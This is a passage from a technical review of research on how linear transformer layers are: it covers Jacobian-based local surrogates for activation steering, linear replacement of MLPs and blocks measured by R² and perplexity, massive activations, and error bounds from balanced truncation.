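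They measure the real gain by running the full model twice, once adding 0.1 times v_k before block k and once subtracting it, and dividing the difference in the final score by 0.2. They did this for ten two-class tasks covering review sentiment, yes/no questions, logical entailment, toxicity, irony, hate speech and offensive language. Each task had three separate sets of prompts. Where there was enough data, they used 400 prompts per class to compute the concept directions, 200 to compute the Jacobians and another 200 to measure the gains.

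### What the gain predictions show

In GPT-2-large, the gain curve's shape differed between tasks. For some tasks the gain climbed almost steadily toward the last layers, while for others it plateaued broadly across the middle and later layers or rose and then fell. The surrogates predicted all these shapes, so a rule such as "always steer at the last block" would discard information they provide. Agreement also stayed high over a broad range when Nettasinghe and Joseph varied the push from 0.01 to 0.5.

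These results are weaker evidence of linearity than they look. For a small enough push, a surrogate that kept all 1,280 dimensions would predict the gains of any smooth network, however nonlinear, because multiplying the Jacobians is the chain rule. The informative finding is that 32 dimensions are enough, but this was shown only for one direction of push at each layer and one direction of readout at the end. The 32 dimensions were chosen to follow that push, and a push in another direction could spread into dimensions that the surrogate lacks.

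Nettasinghe and Joseph also compare averages, setting the average predicted gain curve over one set of prompts against the average measured curve over another. This shows that a task's typical gain curve holds for new prompts from the same task. It does not show how well the surrogate for one prompt predicts the response on that prompt, which is what one would most like to know about a local model.

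Correlation is a weak test here, too. Predictions that were double the true values at every layer would correlate as well as perfect ones. On a task where the gain rises steadily with depth, any prediction that rises with depth gets a perfect rank correlation. Tasks with uneven curves are therefore better evidence.

All of this is evidence that low-order linear models reproduce the transformer's sensitivities around a given prompt, but it does not show that any layer can be replaced. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their surrogate as deliberately local and give no bound on its error.

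### Steering with less energy

The gains also suggest how to spread a steering push over several layers. Let u_k be the size of the push before block k. To first order, the final score moves by the sum of g_k u_k. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of a schedule as the sum of the squared pushes, and the schedule that shifts the score by Δ with the least energy is

u_k = Δ g_k / Σ_j g_j²

The schedule pushes each layer in proportion to its gain. The test used the full GPT-2-large and scaled the schedule until the concept score had moved by a target of 0.05 to 0.2. On every task and target, the schedule needed the least energy or tied for the least. Pushing all layers equally often took two to five times as much energy, and pushing only the last layer often took about ten times as much. Pushing a single early or randomly chosen layer often took even more.

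Much of the advantage over pushing a single layer comes from spreading the push across layers. If all 36 layers had the same gain, pushing them all equally would take 1/36 of the energy of pushing one. The comparison with equal pushes is therefore a better test of the predicted gains, and the two- to fivefold energy saving there is still useful.

One backward pass through the full model, the same computation used in training, gives the exact gain at every layer for a given prompt, so finding this schedule does not require a surrogate. The surrogate's advantage is that it is small enough to analyze. The energy score also does not account for side effects. The targets are small shifts in an internal score, and the experiments do not measure what the steered model writes.

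### Do three sizes of GPT-2 make a scaling rule?

The study's most ambitious claim is that larger models are easier to describe with small local surrogates. The table shows how well predicted gains agree with measured gains, averaged over the tasks and three random seeds. Spearman correlation compares the ranking of the layers, and Pearson correlation compares the gains themselves.

| Model | Dimensions in the full model | Mean Spearman | Mean Pearson |
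|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

All three surrogates have order 32, which is 4.2% of the dimensions in the smallest model and 2.5% in the largest. Despite this smaller share, the fit does not get worse in the larger models. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that greater width makes the Jacobians more stable, but they have not tested this explanation.

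Three models from one family are too few to establish a rule. Even if agreement had nothing to do with size, agreement would still rise with size across three models one time in six. Most of the improvement comes between the medium and large models, so there is no smooth trend to extend to bigger ones. Agreement rises on average, but not for every task. Some tasks were already highly predictable in the smaller models, while others improved sharply only in the largest of the three. The models also differ in both depth and width, and the test did not include GPT-2-XL, the largest model in the family.

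No published study appears to have repeated the gain test on another model family. The closest work on newer models tests whether a layer's Jacobian stays similar from prompt to prompt. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and scored every pair from 0 to 1 by how well their most amplified directions matched.

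For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, the middle layers scored around 0.5. Skifstad and colleagues found the same general pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. This kind of regularity seems to come from training. *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of 38 open models, reports that the main directions of the blocks' Jacobians line up as training proceeds.

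In deletion and replacement experiments, the middle or later-middle layers are usually the easiest to remove or replace, and the first layers are the hardest. If similar Jacobians indicated that a layer was replaceable, the early and late layers would instead be the easiest. Part of the explanation for this mismatch may be that the similarity score compares only the directions in which a block's output moves and ignores which changes to the input cause the movement. Two blocks could score a perfect 1 while responding to entirely different input changes, so no single matrix could replace both.

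Skifstad and colleagues do provide an error bound, which Nettasinghe and Joseph lack. They steer the model toward a reference path through the layers and bound how far the activations can stray from it. The bound adds up each layer's linearization error, as carried forward by the later layers. For a deviation δ, that error is at most

½ L ‖δ‖²

where L measures how sharply the layer curves. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from the largest value in a sample of runs, so a new prompt could exceed it. The bound became looser on Japanese prompts and on prompts written to break the model's safety training, because the linearization error grew, although the steering itself remained stable. It also assumes a controller that corrects the activations at every layer. It says little about an unsteered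 model with one layer replaced.

A simpler measurement can also predict where steering works. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied each model's final word-scoring matrix directly to the vectors at intermediate layers and checked how well it picked up a concept. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-8B, the best score at any layer correlated with how well steering worked at 0.86 to 0.91. The correlation for choosing the layer was 0.63 to 0.92. These figures are not directly comparable with the GPT-2 results because the tasks and outcomes differ. But Billa used no Jacobians, so success at choosing a layer for steering is not by itself strong evidence for a linear model of what happens between layers.

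### A linear system that is exact at one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) constructs a linear system that covers the whole model for one prompt and reproduces its final output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limits of the computer's arithmetic. Golden demonstrates this on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), also included a compressed copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

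The method extends the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, who froze the attention weights. In these models, every nonlinear operation can be written as A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. Golden runs the prompt once, records each A(x), and then treats it as a constant. This freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization step and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. What remains is one matrix for each input token:

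y = J₁⁺ x₁ + J₂⁺ x₂ + … + J_n⁺ x_n

Here x₁ to x_n are the vectors of the prompt's n tokens, and y is the output vector. Golden calls these matrices the *detached Jacobian*.

The near-perfect accuracy follows from algebra and holds only for the prompt that supplied the frozen values. For example, Qwen's activation function, Swish, multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at that value gives the linear function 0.881x, which matches Swish exactly at x = 2. At x = −2, it gives −1.76, while the true output is −0.24.

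The frozen version is inaccurate even for small pushes. Raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises the true output by 0.109, but the frozen version predicts 0.088 because it leaves out the change in the sigmoid. An ordinary Jacobian predicts this small change well, but multiplying it by x = 2 gives 2.18 instead of the true output of 1.76. Adding the right constant would correct the output at x = 2. Golden's surrogate therefore has perfect activation fidelity at one input but unreliable sensitivity fidelity around it.

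A linear map can exactly match any function at a single nonzero input. The matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to f(x), however nonlinear f is. So an error of 10⁻¹³ at one prompt cannot distinguish a nearly linear model from a highly nonlinear one, and it gives no information about the next prompt. Golden acknowledges this limit, describing the models as linear only pointwise and warning that the matrices change greatly a short distance away. Golden also argues that a language model only ever receives vectors for real tokens, so the space between them matters little. That is reasonable for explaining a prediction the model has already made, but another prompt still needs its own matrices.

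The matrices come from the model's own weights, so Golden can split them by layer and sublayer. They also have very few important directions. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which equals 1 when a single direction accounts for the whole matrix. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway", which become readable around layer 25 of Qwen 3 14B.

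Golden also reused a matrix computed on "The Golden Gate" to steer other sentences. With this steering, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The aim was to change the model's answer, so the result doesn't show that the matrix can predict what the model would otherwise have done with a new sentence. A matrix dominated by a few output directions will push the model toward the same words almost regardless of the input it multiplies.

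### Which directions matter near an input

Control theory has its own way of ranking the directions inside a system. *Controllability* is how easily an input moves a part of the state, and *observability* is how strongly that part moves the output. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies both to neural networks near a chosen input. Let B be the Jacobian from the input to all the hidden units, and let C be the Jacobian from the hidden units to the output. Moon defines

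W_C = B Bᵀ and W_O = Cᵀ C

and takes the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_C W_O as the Hankel singular values.

Moon shows this on two toy networks, with four and six hidden units. In the larger one, the two Hankel singular values at the first test input were 0.198 and 0.003, so one direction carried nearly all the influence. At a second input, where the activation functions were almost flat, the larger value fell to 0.060 and the leading direction shifted to different units. A ranking made at one input can therefore be wrong at another.

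These values are also no help in choosing layers, because they contain no information about individual layers. The nonzero eigenvalues of B Bᵀ Cᵀ C are the same as those of (CB)ᵀ(CB), where CB is the network's overall Jacobian from input to output, so Moon's Hankel singular values are just the singular values of that Jacobian. The classical version, used in balanced truncation, also accounts for how the state evolves from step to step, whereas Moon's treats the whole network as a single step. Nettasinghe and Joseph keep the steps, but apart from the concept direction, they choose dimensions only by how strongly a push excites them.

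### From one prompt to many

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers note that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a model's general tendencies with the demands of that prompt. To get a map they can use more widely, they average Jacobians over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer. They then use each layer's matrix in place of all the later layers to read which words an activation inclines the model to produce, now or later in the text.

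*How to track your tangent space* (2026) compares exact local Jacobians with averaged ones on Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. It suggests that the local ones, though more exact for small perturbations, are probably worse for this kind of reading because each prompt's context adds noise. But averaging produces a global map again and loses the accuracy near each prompt that was the reason for working locally.

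An older study, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), tested how well such an average works when the prompts are all of one kind. It looked at how models complete facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For each type of fact, the researchers averaged the Jacobians from eight examples and added a constant. This gave a linear map from the subject's vector at an intermediate layer to the final vector that determines the answer.

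They tested this on 47 types of fact, mainly in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For 48% of these types, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. They compared only the first token of each answer and counted only facts the model got right. The map also did better than a linear regression fitted to eight examples, so the model's derivatives contained information that the eight input-output pairs did not.

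The maps' Jacobians underestimated how much the output changes between subjects, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied them by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. They point to normalization as a reason the Jacobian can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. Going from Miles Davis to another musician is also a much larger step than the pushes of 0.1 in GPT-2, so there is no reason to expect the local slope to hold over that distance.

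How well the maps worked also depended on the layer and the type of fact. For the sport a person plays, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, then abruptly failed. For company CEOs, it never worked. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of those answers.

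## The view that linearity is uneven, learned and conditional

On a third view, a layer's depth is not enough to tell whether it is linear, and a layer that a linear map fits very well may still be impossible to replace with one. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Whipp (2026) fitted a linear map to every MLP in three small models and got R² scores from 0.22 to 0.996, and neighboring blocks sometimes had very different scores. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted whole blocks and found that Mistral 7B becomes more linear with depth, while GPT-2 is about equally linear throughout. The two studies' results for GPT-2 differ sharply, probably because they compute R² differently.

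An older result had already cast doubt on the idea that MLPs are nearly linear. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) wanted to write BERT's output vectors as sums of contributions from its parts, but the MLPs' activation functions were an obstacle. Those functions are almost linear for large enough inputs, so training could in principle have left the MLPs close to linear. To test this, they fitted a least-squares map to each MLP on almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament text. The maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They scored the maps on the tokens used for fitting, but with more than 1,000 tokens for each input dimension, overfitting is negligible.

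### Three jagged profiles

Whipp tested GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, a small model with the Llama design. Each has 12 blocks and uses vectors of 768 numbers. He ran each model on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, solved the least-squares problem exactly on 80% of the tokens, and computed R² on the rest. Block numbers start at 0.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
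| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

No rule about depth fits all three columns. GPT-2's MLPs are most linear near the start and least linear at blocks 5 to 9. Pythia's scores vary irregularly for the first four blocks and then rise almost steadily. In llama-160m, an MLP with an R² of 0.98 comes right before one with 0.39.

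Testing only a few layers can hide this unevenness. Someone who tested only blocks 1, 2, 5, 9 and 11 of Pythia-160m would see R² climb smoothly from 0.45 to 0.99 and miss the peaks at blocks 0 and 3.

GPT-2's low scores in the middle seem to conflict with Balogh, who found that the middle MLPs of GPT-2 Medium could be replaced with little harm to the model's predictions. The models differ in size, but both results could hold even for the same model, because an MLP can be quite nonlinear and still have little effect on the predictions.

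### Is linearity learned?

Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than fixed by the architecture. His main evidence is the contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have the same width, depth and activation function. At block 1, a linear map fits GPT-2's MLP with an R² of 0.95, and replacing the MLP with it raises perplexity by 1.1 points. For Pythia-160m, the R² is 0.45 and perplexity rises by 63 points.

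Whipp describes the two profiles as opposite, but they are closer to unrelated, since their scores in the table correlate at only −0.23. Pythia-160m and llama-160m have different activation functions, yet their scores correlate at 0.68. So the activation function alone doesn't determine which MLPs are linear.

This doesn't rule out an effect from the rest of the architecture. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, and it also encodes token positions differently. Balogh suspects that both differences matter. A cleaner test, which Whipp did not run, would train one architecture several times from different random starting weights and compare the profiles.

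Razzhigaev and colleagues found separate evidence that training changes linearity. The linearity of the residual stream from block to block fell on average during pretraining, then rose after fine-tuning in every model they fine-tuned, including OPT-1.3B. So linearity is at least partly learned, though the architecture may also influence which layers are linear.

### What the linear fit misses

Whipp found that adding simple products of input projections to a linear surrogate usually improved its fit very little. Such products were a plausible guess for what the surrogate misses, because the gated MLPs in llama-160m contain a multiplication. Whipp froze each surrogate and trained a small extra term made of these products. Across all 36 MLPs, the median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain did not correlate with how much variance the linear map had left unexplained.

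A small two-layer network did only slightly better, raising R² from 0.40 to 0.48 on llama-160m's block 1. The missing computation is evidently more complicated than a few products, and a slightly richer surrogate would not capture most of it.

### How reliable are the scores?

The early GPT-2 MLP that wrongly looked nonlinear after 3,000 training steps is in block 1. The variance of its inputs is about 30 million times larger in the widest direction than in the narrowest. Plain gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance, so a step small enough to be stable in the widest direction makes almost no progress in the narrowest. Whipp estimates that the linear layer would need about 50,000 steps to converge.

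The exact scores are similar on other text. Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and each model's new profile correlated with its Wikipedia profile at 0.95 to 0.99. R² changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, and by about 0.20 for the MLP that changed most. All three texts are English prose, so code and dialogue remain untested.

Individual scores are less certain than the profiles. The MLP in GPT-2's block 10 has an R² of 0.67 in the main survey and 0.74 in a run with about twice as many tokens. Whipp attributes that difference to sampling. But when he split the data into five consecutive parts and held out each in turn, the same MLP averaged 0.43, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. He does not explain the gap. The high scores are much steadier, and block 2 scored 0.996 every time.

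### Two ways to get a high R²

High-variance outputs dominate R², so two very different MLPs can both score close to 1. If a layer has two outputs with variances of 99 and 1, a surrogate that predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all has an R² of 0.99.

Whipp tells such cases apart with the median *per-feature R²*, which scores each output dimension separately, and the *effective rank*, his measure of order. To compute the effective rank, take the covariance matrix of the surrogate's outputs and sort its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances along its main directions. On the data used for fitting, the best surrogate of rank k has

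R²_k = (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / Tr(C_YY)

The effective rank is the first k at which this reaches 90% of the full score.

GPT-2's block 2 is the extreme case of an R² score that comes from one direction, with an effective rank of 1 and a median per-feature R² of 0.16. Pythia's block 0 has a lower overall R² but a median per-feature R² of 0.89, so it is close to linear across most of its outputs. A comparison using only overall R² would wrongly rank GPT-2's block 2 as the more linear of the two.

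*Massive activations* may explain the rank-1 cases. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of numbers in the residual stream can be 10,000 times larger than the median. They usually appear suddenly after one early layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the model, and fade in the last few layers. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced them to the MLP of a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, it was the same layer for every kind of input tested.

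Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single number in that MLP's input triggers the jump. In one example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, this number was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. The MLP's output grows roughly with the square of this number, so the mechanism is strongly nonlinear. But a straight line can pass through any two points, so if the number takes one value on a few tokens and stays near another on the rest, a linear map can reproduce the jump almost perfectly. Because the jump is large and lies mostly along one direction, it could account for nearly all of the MLP's variance.

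Whipp's list of high-scoring, low-rank MLPs fits this explanation. It contains blocks 1 and 2 of GPT-2 and blocks 3 and 11 of the other two models. An early MLP in each model might create the massive activations, and the final MLP in the other two might remove them. Neither Whipp nor Salfati tests this idea. A simple check would be to recompute R² without the first token of every sequence.

Massive activations may inflate R², but a surrogate still has to reproduce them. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model stopped working, but setting them to their average values did no harm. A surrogate could reproduce these near-constant values, and so have a very high R², while getting almost everything else wrong.

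### A close fit can still ruin the model

The mismatch between R² and perplexity also occurs outside llama-160m's first MLP. The table compares that MLP with three other early ones from Whipp's survey. Baseline perplexity is about 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m.

| MLP | R² | Median per-feature R² | Effective rank | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 | +2.6 |
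| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 | +1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | +52 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | +76 |

The per-feature score doesn't reliably predict the damage from replacing a layer either. Replacing Pythia's MLP does enormous damage even though it has the best fit across its outputs, while replacing GPT-2's block 1, which has the worst fit, does almost none. Within llama-160m, replacing block 10 does only 8.8 points of damage even though its R² is 0.56. In some models, the first layers seem to be fragile however well a linear map fits them, partly because every later layer receives their errors.

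Whipp's product terms show that a tiny part of an MLP's output variance can account for much of the damage done by a linear surrogate. Adding them to the surrogate for llama-160m's block 0 raised R² by just 0.002 but cut the perplexity increase from 76 points to 43. On *Moby-Dick*, the plain surrogate for this MLP also had a high R², 0.95, yet increased perplexity by 72 points.

Salfati gives an even simpler example from Mistral 7B. Deleting the last block's MLP raised perplexity by 3.05 points, while replacing its output with its average raised it by 4.51. The average is the constant with the smallest squared error on the calibration data, so it fits the MLP's output better than zero does, yet using it hurt the model more than deleting the MLP did.

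The increase from replacing the same block can also differ between studies. Balogh and Whipp both found an increase of more than 50 points for block 2 of Pythia-160m. For block 0, Balogh found an increase of 16.9%, or about 8 points, while Whipp measured 52 points.

### High variance does not mean high importance

Salfati suggests that one reason for the gap between fit and behavior is that the directions with the most variance are often not the ones the model relies on. In GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the residual stream's variance after block 3. Salfati projected the stream at blocks 3 to 8 onto its highest-variance directions and discarded the rest.

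| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (intact model) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Keeping only 95% of the variance destroyed the model, and even the last 0.1% clearly mattered. In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 highest-variance directions with the 128 that best predict the final block's output and found only 4% overlap. Two random sets of 128 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 3%, so variance was hardly better than chance at finding the predictive directions.

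Quemy (2026) found the same thing in a separate study of six models, *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*. Two directions hold 90% of the variance at GPT-2's final layer, and removing the variation along them did not hurt the model's performance on a sample passage. Quemy then added small pushes of equal length in different directions and measured how far the predictions moved. Pushes along the eight highest-variance directions moved them by 0.12 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight most influential directions.

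These experiments alter the residual stream rather than replace a layer, but they suggest that a surrogate with an R² of 0.95 could miss exactly the 5% of the variance that the later layers depend on. An effective rank of 1 means that one direction accounts for 90% of the explained variance, but a rank-1 surrogate might still break the model for the same reason. Whipp expects such layers to compress well, but he inserted only full-rank linear maps.

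Some models concentrate their variance more than others. Quemy's Qwen models have one dominant direction in the middle layer, while Pythia-70m has none at any layer, which is some evidence against massive activations as the explanation for the rank-1 MLP in the larger Pythia-160m. But all six models needed about 70 to 90% of their final layer's dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity. Pythia-160m's block 0 is linear across most of its outputs, yet replacing it still makes the model 52 points worse, so a few dominant directions can't fully explain the gap.

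### Whole blocks in Mistral and GPT-2

Salfati's R² measures something different from Whipp's. The surrogate takes the vector that enters a block and predicts everything the block adds to it, including the output of attention. For Mistral 7B, Salfati lists five of the 32 blocks, with these scores:

| Block | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

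Salfati interprets this to mean that early blocks build features nonlinearly and late blocks refine them almost linearly. The result for the last block has the best support, because Salfati also replaced that block with a linear map. The map had rank 773 and 6.3 million parameters, compared with the block's 218 million, and it raised perplexity on held-out text by 1.71 points. Mistral's perplexity was 11.32 in another of Salfati's experiments, and from that baseline the increase would be about 15%.

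Quemy replaced the last block of several smaller models with a full-rank linear map, and the increases in perplexity were in a similar range: 14% in GPT-2 Medium, 21% in the smallest GPT-2 and 40% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Deleting the block raised perplexity more in every model, from 37 to 170 in the smallest GPT-2. So a linear map can approximate much of what the last block does, but perplexity still rises considerably.

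For GPT-2, Salfati reports an R² of about 0.95 at every block, while Whipp's scores for its MLPs fall as low as 0.22. A whole block should be harder to fit than its MLP, because attention brings in information from other tokens that the surrogate doesn't receive. The blocks score higher anyway, which suggests that the difference comes from how the scores were measured.

Whipp's and Salfati's methods differ in several ways. Whipp subtracts the average output before computing R², so a surrogate gets no credit for predicting that average. Under Salfati's formula it does get credit, which raises the score of any block that adds a similar vector to every token. Salfati also limits the surrogate's output to the directions that hold 95% of the variance in what the block adds. This keeps R² from going much above 0.95, and GPT-2 scores about 0.95 at every block. The similar scores may therefore reflect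 this limit more than any real similarity between the blocks.

Overfitting probably plays only a small part in this disagreement, because Salfati fitted on 8,192 tokens, more than ten for each of GPT-2's 768 input dimensions. Applying both methods to the same tokens would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Did the studies use enough tokens?

Sample size is a more serious problem for Mistral, which has 4,096 input dimensions and only two tokens per dimension. Salfati measured perplexity on separate text but describes computing R² on the calibration tokens themselves. Ordinary least squares with p inputs and n tokens explains about p/n of the variance in its own fitting data even when the outputs are pure noise, and for Mistral p/n is one half.

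Yet block 0 has an R² of 0.17, and block 5 has 0.45. Ordinary least squares could hardly score that low on the calibration data it was fitted to. Salfati added a penalty on large weights, which lowers the score, but does not report the penalty's size. A fixed penalty has the strongest effect where the inputs are small, and the residual stream is smallest in the early blocks. So the penalty could account for part of the rise from 0.17 to 0.93.

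If Salfati did compute R² on held-out tokens after all, the early scores would be too low for another reason. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives how much error least squares adds on new data. If σ² is the variance that no linear map can explain and γ is p/n, the extra error is about

σ² γ / (1 − γ)

With ρ as the share of variance that a linear map could explain given unlimited data, the expected score on held-out text is then roughly

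R² ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ) / (1 − γ)

For Mistral's block 0, γ is 0.5, and an R² of 0.17 would correspond to a ρ of 0.58. Either way, 0.17 is a poor estimate of how linear that block is.

The same formula helps explain why Whipp's two surrogates for TinyLlama-1.1B had an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07. The median per-feature R² was −0.02 in the early MLP and −0.21 in the deep one, so each surrogate predicted a typical output worse than a constant would. TinyLlama has 2,048 input dimensions, and Whipp does not say exactly how many tokens he used for it. If he fitted on 12,000, as in his main survey, an output with no linear relation to the input would have an R² of −0.21, the same as the median in the deep MLP. With 24,000 tokens, as in his larger runs, it would have an R² of −0.09.

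Using too few tokens therefore probably lowered the TinyLlama scores. Correcting for this raises the overall R² to between 0.20 and 0.23 with 12,000 tokens, or between 0.12 and 0.15 with 24,000. The correction is rough because it assumes that tokens are independent and that the unexplained part is unrelated to the input. Even with the correction, both MLPs would remain strongly nonlinear. Whipp treats the result only as an indication.

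Whipp's main survey is much safer, with about 16 tokens for each input dimension. The correction raises GPT-2's lowest score from 0.22 to 0.27 and hardly changes the high ones, so sample size can't explain the jagged profiles. It is uncertain whether larger models also have jagged profiles, because no one appears to have published a similar survey of a model with several billion parameters.

### Replacing several blocks

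Salfati calls linearity "conditional" because a surrogate is fitted to the inputs that the intact model produces. Replacing an earlier block changes those inputs, so the surrogate may no longer be accurate. When Salfati replaced five blocks of Mistral 7B one after another, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points. Salfati blames the changing inputs and errors that build up in the residual stream, and recommends replacing no more than one block.

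The fall in R² is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Salfati does not say which five blocks were replaced. If the replacements began at the last block and moved toward the first, R² would have fallen anyway, since block 25 scores only 0.64 in the intact model. Comparing each block's R² before and after the other replacements would separate their effect from differences that already existed between the blocks.

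Other methods also do far better than Salfati's when several blocks are replaced. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, Su and colleagues' best eight linear replacements worsened its score by only 8.5 points. This is a favorable case because they chose the layers through a large search. But it suggests that much of the 151-point increase came from Salfati's choice of blocks or way of fitting the replacements, perhaps including the small number of tokens used.

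## Can an error bound tell which layers are replaceable?

Engineers who simulate circuits or power grids often replace a large model with a much smaller one, a practice called *reduced-order modeling*. For some kinds of model, they can calculate an upper bound on the error in advance. An equally good bound for transformers would let an auditor find the replaceable layers without testing each one, but the classical guarantees don't cover attention or MLPs. The closest substitute, the bound in Neural Block Linearization, is too loose to guarantee anything useful about a model with thousands of dimensions. It can still be used to rank layers, but ranking layers by it selects almost the same ones as plain cosine distance.

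### The best low-rank approximation of a matrix

The simplest error bound applies to a single matrix. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its *singular values* σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure the stretching. The Eckart–Young theorem (1936) shows that the best rank-k approximation keeps the k largest singular values with their directions and sets the rest to zero. For any input of length 1, the output error is at most σ_{k+1}, the largest singular value left out.

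If a matrix has singular values 5, 2, 0.1 and 0.05, its best rank-2 approximation has an error of at most 0.1 for any input of length 1, and no other rank-2 matrix has a smaller worst-case error.

For a linear surrogate, the average error on real inputs matters more than the worst case. Replacing the surrogate's matrix W with a lower-rank matrix W_k adds an average squared error of

‖(W − W_k) C_XX^½‖²

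where the bars mean the sum of all squared entries. The theorem then applies to W C_XX^½ instead of W. The squared singular values of that product are the eigenvalues in Whipp's formula for effective rank, so Eckart–Young is the reason that formula gives the best possible R² at each order.

A researcher can use this to calculate exactly how much error they add by lowering a surrogate's order. They can't use it to determine whether the layer has a good surrogate in the first place, because W does not include the layer's nonlinear part.

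### Balanced truncation

A component with memory needs a stronger result, because an error at one step can affect every later step. Control theory has one for systems of the form

h(k+1) = A h(k) + B x(k)

y(k) = C h(k) + D x(k)

Here x(k) is the input at step k, y(k) is the output, and h(k) is a state that carries information forward. The method is *balanced truncation*, and Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, set it out for neural networks. It starts from two matrices, both sums over i from zero to infinity:

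P = Σ Aⁱ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)ⁱ

Q = Σ (Aᵀ)ⁱ Cᵀ C Aⁱ

P measures how strongly inputs excite each part of the state, and Q measures how strongly each part affects the outputs. The *Hankel singular values* are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, so a part of the state ranks high only if inputs excite it and it affects the outputs.

Suppose a system has two independent states. The first has a value of 100 in P and 0.0001 in Q, and the second has a value of 1 in both. The first state varies far more, but its Hankel singular value is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the second, so ranking by variance would keep the wrong state. Salfati and Quemy found that variance is similarly misleading in transformers, so a measure that also accounts for the effect on the output would be useful there.

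Balanced truncation changes the coordinates of the state so that P and Q become the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. It then deletes the states with the smallest values. If r states remain out of n, the error is at most

2 (σ_{r+1} + … + σ_n)

With Hankel singular values of 5, 2, 0.1 and 0.05, keeping two states gives an error bound of 2 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.30. For any input sequence of size 1 (the square root of its summed squares), the error in the output sequence has size at most 0.30. No two-state system can guarantee an error below 0.1, the largest value discarded, so the bound is at most three times the best possible guarantee.

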